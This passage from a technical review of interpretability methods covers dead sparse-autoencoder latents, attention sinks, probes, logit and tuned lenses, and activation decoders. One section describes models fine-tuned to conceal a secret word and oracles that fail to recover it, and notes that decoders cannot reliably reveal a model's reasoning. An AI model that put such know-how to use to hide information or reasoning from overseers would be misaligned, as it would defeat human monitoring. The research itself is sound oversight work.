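For the other cases, the remedy is whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally along every principal component. It brought the initial death rate to zero in every model tested. On Evo1, the death rate fell steadily as the variances were gradually evened out, and it reached zero a little over halfway to full whitening. This supports the view that the uneven variance caused the deaths. However, whitening also requires the SAE to reconstruct directions that barely vary as accurately as those that vary most, which may use up latents on noise.

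Simon and colleagues recommend whitening when the effective rank is below about 2% of the dimensions. But three of the eight models whose layers fell below that limit had at most 2.3% dead latents after centring, so the death rate after centring is worth checking before whitening the data.

#### Attention outputs in language models

A milder version of the same problem affects SAEs trained on the outputs of attention layers. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) found that these outputs have an effective rank of about 60% of the available dimensions. The figure is about 90% for feed-forward outputs and for the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. In a public set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, dead latents were most common where the effective rank was low, namely in all the attention outputs and the last two feed-forward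 layers.

These percentages aren't comparable with those in the table above, because Wang and colleagues calculate $p_i$ from standard deviations instead of variances. For two directions with standard deviations of 10 and 1, their version gives an effective rank of 1.36 and the variance version gives 1.06.

Their remedy starts the latents in the directions where the activations vary most, without changing the activations themselves. In an SAE with a million latents, this was not enough by itself, but combining it with SparseAdam, an optimizer that updates a latent's weights only when they have a nonzero gradient, cut the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1%. AuxK left fewer dead latents than the new starting directions did without SparseAdam, but its reconstructions were worse, so the latents it revived evidently contributed little.

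Wang and colleagues found a correlation between low rank and dead latents, but they acknowledge that the causal mechanism is unresolved. The Evo1 experiment makes a causal link more plausible, but Evo1 is a far more extreme case. The new starting directions helped there only when Simon and colleagues confined all 8,192 latents to a line or a plane, which defeats the purpose of a large dictionary.

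The low rank is a property of the language model itself. Wang and colleagues found that keeping only the strongest 39.1% of directions in an attention output recovered over 99% of the prediction performance lost by removing the output entirely. For feed-forward outputs, they had to keep 95.3% of directions. They attribute much of the difference to the matrix that combines the attention heads' outputs, because it shrinks some directions.

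### Unstable codes

*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* attributes dead latents to overlap between dictionary directions. When two directions nearly coincide, a tiny change in the input can switch the best sparse code from one to the other. The encoder can't reproduce such jumps because it is a single matrix multiplication followed by a simple function like ReLU. During training, some latents end up below zero and stop receiving gradient.

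The proposed remedy adds a penalty on squared activations, which makes the best code change more smoothly, and weakens the ordinary sparsity penalty for latents that fire often. The paper compares this design, AEN-SAE, with TopK SAEs trained without auxiliary losses. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures:

| Activations | Active latents per input (approx.) | Dead, TopK | Dead, AEN-SAE | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, AEN-SAE |
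|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, strong overlap | 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% | 0.470 | 0.507 |
| Pythia 70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.680 | 0.632 |
| Pythia 70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 0.580 | 0.400 |

The remedy usually revives many latents, but it made the problem worse in the sparser Pythia setting. On Llama, the TopK SAE reconstructed the activations much better even though four fifths of its latents were dead.

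The artificial test may not separate this explanation from the one based on the mean. The experiment makes the dictionary directions overlap by giving them all a large shared component. If an input is the sum of 16 such directions with equal positive coefficients, that component appears in every input, and $\gamma$ is about 12. The TopK formula would then give an initial death rate of about 96% for the experiment's 1,024 directions, close to the 97.7% measured after training. Repeating the test with centred activations would show how much of the death rate comes from the overlap itself.

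### Latents that fire rarely

Some latents classified as dead do fire if researchers wait long enough. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained SAEs on artificial activations made from 16,384 known features. When they allowed only about 15 active latents per input, two TopK-like designs had many dead latents despite an auxiliary loss. These latents still fired occasionally, but at rates far below the cutoff for being counted as dead. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't report how many fired, and they suspect that training had settled on a poor solution. Two other designs didn't have this problem, including a ReLU SAE whose sparsity penalty increased gradually at the start of training.

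Whether a latent counts as dead depends partly on the length of the test, as it does for neurons. Wang and colleagues call a latent dead if it never fires in 10 million tokens, while Simon and colleagues use 100,000 inputs. A latent that fires once in a million tokens has a 90% chance of not firing in the shorter test, but would fire about ten times on average in the longer one. Rare firing probably explains few of the dead latents that Simon and colleagues found, because the proportion of dead latents had levelled off by about 100,000 inputs.

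*Feature Starvation* also acknowledges that some of its latents on Llama may be dead because 400 million training tokens are too few to activate the most specialized of the 131,072. More data would help those latents, but it would do little for a latent whose constant part keeps it below zero on any realistic input.

### What a death rate reveals about the network

Latents can die for reasons unrelated to how many concepts a network has, so a high death rate is weak evidence that the network has fewer concepts than the dictionary has room for. The latents that Simon and colleagues counted before training were random directions, so their death rate could not depend on how many concepts there were to learn. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments with artificial data, some latents went unused even though the SAEs had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features.

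Simon and colleagues tested the effect of centring on a real network, ESM3, by counting how many of 187 known biological concepts, such as types of protein region, at least one SAE latent could detect reliably. An SAE with 8,192 latents detected 73 without centring and 127 with it. A centred SAE with only 2,048 latents detected 100. The network and layer were the same each time, so the low count without centring was due to the SAE's starting point, not a lack of concepts in ESM3.

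A lower death rate doesn't guarantee that the SAE detects more concepts. Rescaling each token's activations instead of centring them reduced the death rate on ESM3 to about 20%, but the SAE detected fewer concepts than it had without any preprocessing.

For an SAE of fixed size and sparsity, the death rate before training reflects the geometry of the activations, mainly how large their constant offset is and how unevenly they vary. After training, it also depends on the training settings. In a centred SAE for Stable Diffusion 3.5 that started with no dead latents, a strong enough sparsity penalty left about 80% of them dead. Researchers can study the geometry without training an SAE by calculating $\gamma$ and the effective rank directly from a batch of activations.

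Four directions contain 99% of the variance in Evo1's activations, but this doesn't measure how many concepts the model represents. A concept that changes the activations only slightly could lie along any of the other 4,092 directions.

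## Why do many attention heads look only at the first token?

Many attention heads in a language model put nearly all their weight on the first token, or on a delimiter such as a full stop, whatever the text is about. A head that seems to do nothing may really be idle, because an attention head, unlike a dead latent, is part of the network under study.

### How a head can do nothing

Each token has a value vector, which is what a head passes on when it attends to that token. The head's output at token $i$ is the weighted sum

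$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} = 1,$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$. Because the softmax forces the weights to add up to 1, a head can't ignore every token. If it has nothing useful to add, it can put its weight on a token whose value vector is short.

Suppose the first token gets a weight of 0.97 and its value has length 0.1, while the other 0.03 goes to tokens whose values have length 2. The length of the output is then at most

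$$0.97 \times 0.1 + 0.03 \times 2 = 0.157.$$

If the first token's value also had length 2, the same weights would give an output at least 1.88 long. The two heads would have identical attention maps, but only the original head is nearly idle. A map can also make an idle head look active. If a head splits its attention equally between two tokens with opposite values, its output is zero.

### From null attention to dormant heads

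*Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) measured this pattern in GPT-2 small on sentences from Wikipedia. On average, 57% of attention went to the first token, and in some heads it was over 97%. Uniform attention would give the first token about 14% in a sentence of 28 tokens, the average length in their corpus. Vig and Belinkov suggested that a head attends to the first token by default when it finds nothing relevant. They called this "null attention" and excluded it from their analysis.

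In 2023, Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues named the tokens that attract this attention "attention sinks". They found that a model reading a long text through a sliding window has to keep these tokens to perform well. In 2024, Mingjie Sun and colleagues linked sinks to massive activations, a few extreme values that appear mostly at the first token or at delimiters. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) gives their size as 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical activation.

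Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, showed that a head can switch between working and idling. They trained a small model on sequences in which each character usually depended only on the one before it, but after any of three trigger characters the model had to repeat the character before the trigger. The model's single attention head learned to do this copying. At a trigger it attended to the preceding character, and everywhere else it attended to the start-of-sequence marker, whose value vector was the shortest. Zeroing the head's output ruined the copying but left the other predictions unaffected.

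Layer 16 of Llama 2 7B has a similar head. On Wikipedia articles it attended to the first token, and zeroing its output barely changed the model's loss. On computer code from GitHub it attended to other tokens, and zeroing its output raised the loss significantly. A researcher who tested the head only on Wikipedia would have called it idle, just as a narrow test set can make a live neuron look dead.

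Guo and colleagues attribute attention sinks to a feedback loop in training. When a token's value vector is short, a head that has nothing to add benefits from moving attention to that token, and the extra attention pushes the vector closer to zero. Their observations of OLMo-7B during training fit this account. In one layer, the share of attention going to the first token and the full stops rose above 90%, while their value vectors shrank far more than those of other tokens.

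### Why the first token?

Language models usually let a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that every other token can therefore attend to the first token, which can attend only to itself. As a result, the first token's representation can't depend on the rest of the text.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how Llama and Qwen models use the fact that the first token attends only to itself. Because of this, each attention layer applies the same fixed linear map to the first token in every text. This moves it towards a direction that one or two early feed-forward layers amplify enormously. In seven models, at least 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first but rarely did so later in a text, so a token's position matters much more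 than its meaning. Delimiters behave like first tokens because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

The huge values stay in the residual stream until a late layer cancels them. Before that, normalization shrinks the token's other values almost to zero. Suppose a vector has 4,096 entries, one equal to 3,000 and the rest to 1. Normalization rescales it to length 64, which turns the large entry into about 64 and the others into about 0.02. This removes almost everything that distinguished the first token of one text from the first token of another, so its key is nearly the same in every text and heads can easily learn to find it.

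However, sinks can form without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained several 7-billion-parameter models from scratch. In the standard design, 46.0% of heads had a sink and the largest activation was 3,818. Changing where the model applies normalization cut the largest activation to 92, but 42.0% of heads still had a sink, and the model predicted text about equally well. Using 8 dimensions per head instead of 128 had a larger effect on sinks, leaving only 4.1% of heads with one, perhaps because small heads have too few dimensions to separate the sink's key from the others.

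Removing massive activations from a trained model can still weaken the sink. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on Llama-3.2-1B that changed one entry of the first token's vector just before the layer that amplifies it. The massive activations disappeared, and the average attention weight on the first token in the next layer fell from 0.89 to about 0.46. A model that learned to form sinks using massive activations evidently depends on them, although a model trained without them forms sinks by another mechanism.

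### How many heads are idle?

In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues counted the heads whose average weight on the first token exceeded 0.8. These made up 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. If all these heads were idle, nearly half of the 8B model's heads could be removed.

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested what happens without them. They compared 12 measures of idleness on 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters. One was the average weight on the first token. Another was the average length of a head's output, divided by the average for its layer. For each input, they zeroed the heads that a measure marked as idle, and they recorded accuracy on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. The table gives the largest share of heads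 they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original:

| Model | Chosen by weight on the first token | Chosen by the best other measure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.56% | 17.11% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.46% | 19.54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.25% | 7.54% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.04% | 9.88% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.61% | 12.18% |

Relative output length was the best measure in eight of the 14 models. The right-hand column has a slight advantage because it takes the best of 11 measures for each model, but that can't explain a gap as large as OLMo-2's.

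These figures don't prove that the zeroed heads were unused, because other components can compensate for a missing head. MMLU is also multiple choice, so zeroing a head that matters for writing longer texts might not lower the score.

In Llama-3.1-8B, 46% of heads had a strong sink, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could zero only about 9% when they chose heads by their weight on the first token. The two studies used different prompts, but averaging across tokens could account for much of the gap. For example, a head that puts all its weight on the first token at four out of every five tokens, and none at the fifth, has an average weight of 0.8. Zeroing that head for the whole text also removes its output at every fifth token.

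The weight on the first token also depends heavily on the dataset. To mark 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct as idle, the researchers needed a threshold of 0.077 on MMLU but 0.265 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. A head that gives the first token 8% of its attention hardly has a sink there, which may be why removing such heads did so much damage. The thresholds for relative output length varied much less, from 0.457 to 0.435.

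### What is the sink for?

On the simplest account, attending to the first token is a no-op, meaning it changes nothing. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start marker. In their example, the start marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest.

They also propose that idling helps because sinks slow the mixing of information between tokens. Every attention layer adds to this mixing, and in a deep model with a long text, too much of it could make the tokens' representations nearly indistinguishable. When they replaced one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" with "best", the change spread much further through Gemma 7B if they had removed the start marker. They also trained small models on texts of different lengths, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Sinks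 were almost absent in models trained on 128-token texts and much more common in those trained on longer ones.

These results fit the over-mixing account, but they don't rule out the simpler one, since a longer text also contains more irrelevant tokens for a head to avoid. The two accounts are compatible, because the simpler one describes what the head does and the over-mixing account explains why that is useful.

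Removing the start marker is also a drastic test, because it forces an idle head to put all its attention weight on ordinary tokens, whereas zeroing the head leaves it idle. In the example above, ordinary tokens received 0.03 of the weight. Without the first token, the softmax scales these weights up by a factor of 33, and an output that was at most 0.157 long can reach a length of 2.

This may explain why models can depend heavily on a token that carries no information. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model with the marker always in first place, and removing the marker raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. A model trained without a fixed marker used whatever token came first as its sink and reached a loss of 2.70. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that removing sinks from a trained model made it worse, although moderately weakening them improved its results.

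A third possibility is that the model uses the sink's value vector. If that vector is large and nearly the same for every input, attending to the sink adds a fixed vector to the other tokens, much like a bias. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) also calls the first token a bias, but in the sense that its key attracts surplus attention while its value is small and adds little.

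Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found both kinds of sink in vision transformers, which apply attention to patches of an image. In one large model, some sinks had values less than a fifth as long as those of other tokens, as the no-op account predicts. Others, mostly in deeper layers, had values of normal length and added nearly the same vector to every patch. The researchers then changed the sinks and measured the effect on the model's final representation of the image:

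| Change | Sinks with short values | Sinks with long values |
|---|---|---|
| Set the sink's value to zero | small effect | large effect |
| Use a sink's value from another image | small effect | fairly small effect |
| Use an ordinary token's value | large effect | large effect |
| Block attention to the sink | large effect | large effect |

The first row distinguishes the no-op account from the bias account, because a no-op needs only a value vector close to zero, whereas a bias needs a particular one. The second row suggests that the long value vectors carry little information about the individual image. Blocking attention doesn't distinguish the two accounts, so we can't use the damage from removing a start marker to tell which kind of sink a language model has.

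### Giving heads another way to do nothing

If heads use sinks because the softmax can't output zero, giving them another way to be silent should make the sinks disappear. One way is to add a term to the softmax's denominator, as Evan Miller proposed in 2023. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss models have a learned version of this term in each head. If $s_t$ is the score of token $t$ and $b$ the learned number, the weight becomes

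$$\frac{e^{s_t}}{e^b + \sum_k e^{s_k}} = g\,\frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}, \qquad g = \sigma\Big(\ln \sum_k e^{s_k} - b\Big).$$

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves this identity, which shows that the extra term acts as a gate $g$ on ordinary attention. A sink token whose value is exactly zero has the same effect. If the sink receives a weight of 0.97, then $g = 0.03$.

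Replacing the softmax can also prevent attention sinks. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that a softmax head must form a sink to do well on a task where it should act only at a trigger. A head that used ReLU instead learned the same task without a sink. Guo and colleagues got the same result on their copying task.

The best evidence from large models comes from Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. They trained 15-billion-parameter models with gates that multiply part of the attention calculation by a number between 0 and 1. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better:

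| Gate | Attention on the first token | Average of each layer's largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| On each head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| On each head's output, but never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |
| On each head's output, but the same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |

A gate that could close at the current token nearly eliminated the sink, but when the gate could not go below 0.5, the sink remained almost as strong as before. These results strongly support the view that heads use sinks to switch themselves off. They don't count against the over-mixing account, because a closed gate also prevents mixing. With the gate on the value vectors, massive activations again largely disappeared while a substantial sink remained.

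Sun, Canziani and colleagues confirmed in their 7-billion-parameter models that gates have to respond to the current token to weaken sinks. Fixed gates and gates that depended only on position left strong sinks. Gating may not weaken sinks in every setting, though. In a small pilot experiment, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) found that gating halved the largest activations without a comparable drop in the attention going to sinks.

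In vision transformers, gating replaced one kind of sink with another. Fesser and colleagues found that it reduced no-op sinks from 0.25 per image to zero but raised sinks with long value vectors from 0.09 to 3.80. Someone who looked only at the attention maps would see more sinks and might conclude that the gate had failed to give heads a way to switch off.

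## What does it mean when a probe or lens finds nothing?

An attention map shows which tokens a head draws on, but not what information the activations contain. To find that information, researchers often use a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer, while a nonlinear probe has at least one hidden layer. The logit lens needs no training. It feeds the activations of a middle layer into a language model's output layer, skipping the layers in between, and returns the words with the highest scores.

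Both tools depend on the network storing information in a particular form. A linear probe can detect a property only if it varies along some direction in the activations, and the logit lens can decode a middle layer only if that layer uses the same directions for words as the last layer. If either tool finds nothing, the information may be missing, or the network may store it in a different form.

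### Two facts and their XOR

Suppose a network stores two independent yes-or-no facts, $a$ and $b$, each as $+1$ or $-1$ along its own direction, and each is true half the time. A researcher probes for $a$ XOR $b$, which is true when exactly one of them is true. A linear probe on the two directions estimates the probability

$$p = \sigma(w_1 a + w_2 b + c).$$

Neither fact alone helps predict the label, so the training loss is lowest when $w_1$, $w_2$ and $c$ are all zero. The probe then gives every input a probability of 50%, and its accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing. If the researcher adds the product $ab$ as a third input, the probe's accuracy rises to 100%, because the product is $-1$ exactly when the label is true.

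The 50% score shows that these two directions don't contain the XOR in linear form, but it doesn't show that the information is missing. The 100% score can also mislead, because the network may never compute the XOR. A probe with access to the product can learn all 16 ways to label the four combinations of $a$ and $b$, including those the network never uses.

### The Othello network

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer language model on 20 million games of Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. The model received only lists of moves and learned to predict a legal next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorization can't explain this, because the error rate was only 0.02% when the training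 games left out one of the four possible opening moves.

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, to find out whether the model kept track of the board. Linear probes misclassified 20.4% to 23.1% of squares, depending on the layer, only slightly fewer than with an untrained copy of the model. Nonlinear probes misclassified as few as 1.7%. The researchers concluded that if the model represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

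Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear form by changing the labels. Instead of black and white, they labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The last row of the table gives their error rates, and the other rows come from Li and colleagues:

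| Probe | Labels | Network | After layer 1 | After layer 4 | After layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | untrained | 26.7% | 28.0% | 28.7% |
| Linear | black, white, empty | trained | 21.9% | 20.6% | 22.2% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | untrained | 25.5% | 25.8% | 26.2% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | trained | 11.3% | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | trained | 5.2% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

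The black and white labels failed for the same reason as the XOR label. Let $m$ be $+1$ for "mine" and $-1$ for "yours", and let $t$ be $+1$ when black is about to move and $-1$ when white is. A disc is black when $mt = 1$, and only a nonlinear probe can compute that product.

A linear probe can still detect empty squares. About 47% of squares held a disc, so a probe that detected every empty square and assigned disc colours at random would be wrong on about 23.5% of squares, close to the error that Li and colleagues found.

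Nanda and colleagues also checked that the model used this encoding. They flipped a disc in the model's representation by adding the "mine" direction to its activations, then compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations unchanged. The earlier linear probes therefore failed even though the model tracks the board, because it stores whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, not the disc's colour.

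### Why not always use a stronger probe?

The nonlinear probe recovered the board even with the wrong labels, but using one every time isn't necessarily safer, because a strong probe can learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve the whole input, an expressive enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

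Their control tasks measure this ability. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, the control task gives each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and keeps that tag wherever the word appears. The network has no reason to represent these tags, so the probe has to memorize them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang got these results on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model:

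| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was 0.1 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points more accurate on the random ones. Its high accuracy is therefore weak evidence about how ELMo represents parts of speech.

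Selectivity also depends on the representation being probed, though, because memorizing random tags requires identifying each word, which is easier in some layers than in others. ELMo's second layer had 96.6% accuracy on the real tags, slightly lower than the first layer's, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions the assumption that accuracy on a control task comes only from the probe.

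The untrained network in the Othello study serves a similar purpose. Nonlinear probes on its activations misclassified at least 25.4% of board squares, so they evidently couldn't reconstruct the board from whatever record of the moves those activations preserve.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used probes to predict, from a model's activations before it began to answer, whether it would solve a problem. For one version of GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe scored 0.64 and a nonlinear one 0.76, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper suggests that reasoning moves the signal into a nonlinear form. The result is hard to interpret because some of the gain may come from the stronger probe, and a control task would help show how much.

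### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, in a post called *interpreting GPT*. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final activations into logits, then

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\, W_U.$$

On GPT-2, the logit lens's readings move fairly steadily towards the final prediction from layer to layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that the logit lens often fails on other models. In the paper's GPT-Neo-2.7B example, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top word in more than half the layers was often the word the model had just read.

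The lens also systematically favoured some words. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues compared the average probability of each word according to the lens with its average probability in the model's final output. At most layers, the two distributions differed by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the final outputs of two Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed by 0.0068 bits.

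These models predict text well, so their middle layers must contain useful information. Belrose and colleagues give two reasons why the lens misses it. Later layers may add roughly the same vector to every input, and the lens leaves that vector out. The directions that represent words can also change from layer to layer. Suppose a middle layer stores "Paris" along a direction $u$, but the output layer reads it from a perpendicular direction $v$. Then $u \cdot v = 0$, so the lens gives "Paris" a score of zero, however strongly the middle layer represents it.

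The tuned lens corrects both problems with a learned translator for each layer, consisting of a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

In the example, $A_\ell$ can learn to turn $u$ into $v$. Belrose and colleagues tested the method on models with up to 20 billion parameters, and its predictions had lower perplexity and much less bias than those of the logit lens. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports a similar improvement from a learned linear lens, which raised decoding accuracy in the middle layers from 0.05–0.08 to 0.30–0.36.

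#### Does the translator add information?

A trained translator might supply information that the layer doesn't contain. To reduce this risk, Belrose and colleagues trained the translator to match the model's final output instead of the true next word, so training doesn't reward it for predicting the next word better than the model does. They also looked for the directions with the most influence on the tuned lens at one layer of Pythia-410M, then erased each one from the model. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model.

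If erasing information from a layer changes both the tuned lens's output and the model's, that is good evidence that the lens relies on information the model uses. It doesn't show when the model computes an answer. If a middle layer holds only "France" and "capital", the lens's translator could learn to produce "Paris" from them before the model does. Erasing "France" would still affect both outputs.

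A tuned lens can also return an empty result that looks like a prediction. If an activation contains little information about the next word, the lens can best match the model's final output by predicting common words. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found that the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, compared with about a third at the last layer. They interpret the first-layer predictions as early guesses by the model.

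To check whether the translator's training was responsible, they reduced the weight of the word "the" in training by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top prediction in the early layers. This counts against a simple training bias towards that word, but it is unclear whether the model computes a prediction at this stage or the translator produces one from an uninformative activation.

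#### Blank readings from a model that can do the task

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) found that the logit lens can find almost no correct answers on a task even when a small intervention makes the model succeed at it. The intervention adds a function vector, which is the average difference between the model's activations with and without worked examples in the prompt. With this vector, Llama-3.1-8B named the capitals of 88.0% of countries. Without the vector, the lens's top ten tokens included the right answer for at most 5.6% of countries. Ten of the 72 combinations of task and model showed such a gap.

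Nadaf concludes that the vector works through information the lens can't read, but the blank readings may have been correct. The 5.6% came from the last of the 32 layers, where the logit lens gives the model's own prediction, so without the vector the model seldom ranked the answer among its ten most likely next tokens. The scoring also differed, because the vector counted as successful if a correct answer appeared anywhere in the five tokens the model generated, while the lens covered only the next token.

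Nadaf's tuned lens made little difference, but it could only rescale and shift each activation separately. Because it couldn't turn one direction into another, this result is weak evidence against Belrose and colleagues' explanation.

A nonlinear probe found the answer in five of the ten cases. When the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B had to give the first letter of a word, the right letter was in the logit lens's top ten for 8.1% of words and in the probe's top ten for 91.2%. A control probe trained on shuffled labels had the right letter in its top ten for 34.6%. The control also prevented a false finding on the task of naming an object's colour. The probe scored 82–88% on all six models, but the control scored 88–99%, because a list of ten common colours nearly always includes the right one.

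### Decoders that answer in words

An activation oracle, one of the newer tools, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary sentences. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it, then tested whether oracles could name the word. An oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named it 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with the same secret named it only 35% of the time, and those trained on a model with a different secret named it 71% of the time.

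The word was still present in the oracle's own activations, where a linear probe could identify it far more often than chance. The probability the oracle gave to the word recovered the most when Bersia and Gaintseva removed the oracle's training changes from layers 18 to 23. In a model with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", oracles trained on the "leaf" model tended to miss only "leaf", and those trained on the "moon" model tended to miss only "moon". The oracle may learn to leave out a word that appears in every training example because the word doesn't help it tell the examples apart. The gap was smaller for models trained to refuse all questions about the secret. The study covered only one base model and five words.

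*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced natural language autoencoders, which describe activations without needing questions. One model describes an activation in words, another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description, and training rewards accurate reconstructions. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tracks what the descriptions for Qwen3-8B contained during training and suggests several reasons why they leave things out.

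The activation may not contain the information. In one test, the descriptions had to show whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, which depends on what the model would have done without the hint. Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and better training methods didn't help.

In other cases, training doesn't reward descriptions for including the information. The descriptions got better at mentioning plausible methods for solving maths problems early in training, then got worse, even though the reconstructions kept improving. *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, a 2026 post, tested publicly available autoencoders on similar problems and concluded that they can't reliably reveal a model's reasoning. A description that leaves out a step is therefore weak evidence that the model skipped it.

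The decoder may also need more training. Secret words appeared increasingly often in the descriptions for most of training, so an earlier version would have missed words that a later one found.

Whether a tool finds anything also depends on the layer and token it reads. Bazzani and Mossing trained their basic autoencoder on layer 24, but for six secret words it did better with activations from an early layer. It also named secret words far more often at the start of the model's reply than elsewhere. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that descriptions named the secret word at only 14% to 27% of token positions. At the lower rate, a researcher who checked ten independent positions would miss the word about 22% of the time ($0.86^{10}$), and one who checked ten neighbouring positions could miss it more often.

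## How can a failure of the tool be told from a fact about the network?

A researcher who gets a blank result can run a few controls that work for almost any tool. Each one changes only one thing, such as the tool, the network or the activation of a silent unit. The controls rule out different explanations, so one is rarely enough.

### Changing the tool

If a second tool finds something in the same network on the same inputs, the first tool's empty result doesn't mean there was nothing to find. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with artificial activations in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, built each activation from about 20 of them, and trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents. When every direction appeared equally often, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE, which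 picks the largest activations across a batch of inputs instead of for each input, closely matched only three. Both SAEs learned from the same kind of data, so BatchTopK missed directions that were present in it.

Agreement between tools is weaker evidence when they all depend on the same condition, as all four did in the two-pixel example. A second tool is most useful when it doesn't rely on the first one's assumptions. A real patch, for example, doesn't use the gradient that attribution patching needs.

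Trying more tools also makes a false finding more likely. If each tool has an independent 5% chance of finding something where there is nothing, the chance that at least one of ten tools will do so is 40%. Researchers who keep switching tools after a blank result, but stop at the first positive one, run this risk. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a well-known 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotional content, because the analysis involved many tests with no correction for their number.

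### Changing the network

The reverse control applies the same tool and settings to another network. Comparing networks trained from different random seeds shows whether an empty output comes from the training recipe or from chance in one run. The researcher has to compare network-wide statistics, such as the share of silent units, because unit 17 in one network doesn't correspond to unit 17 in another.

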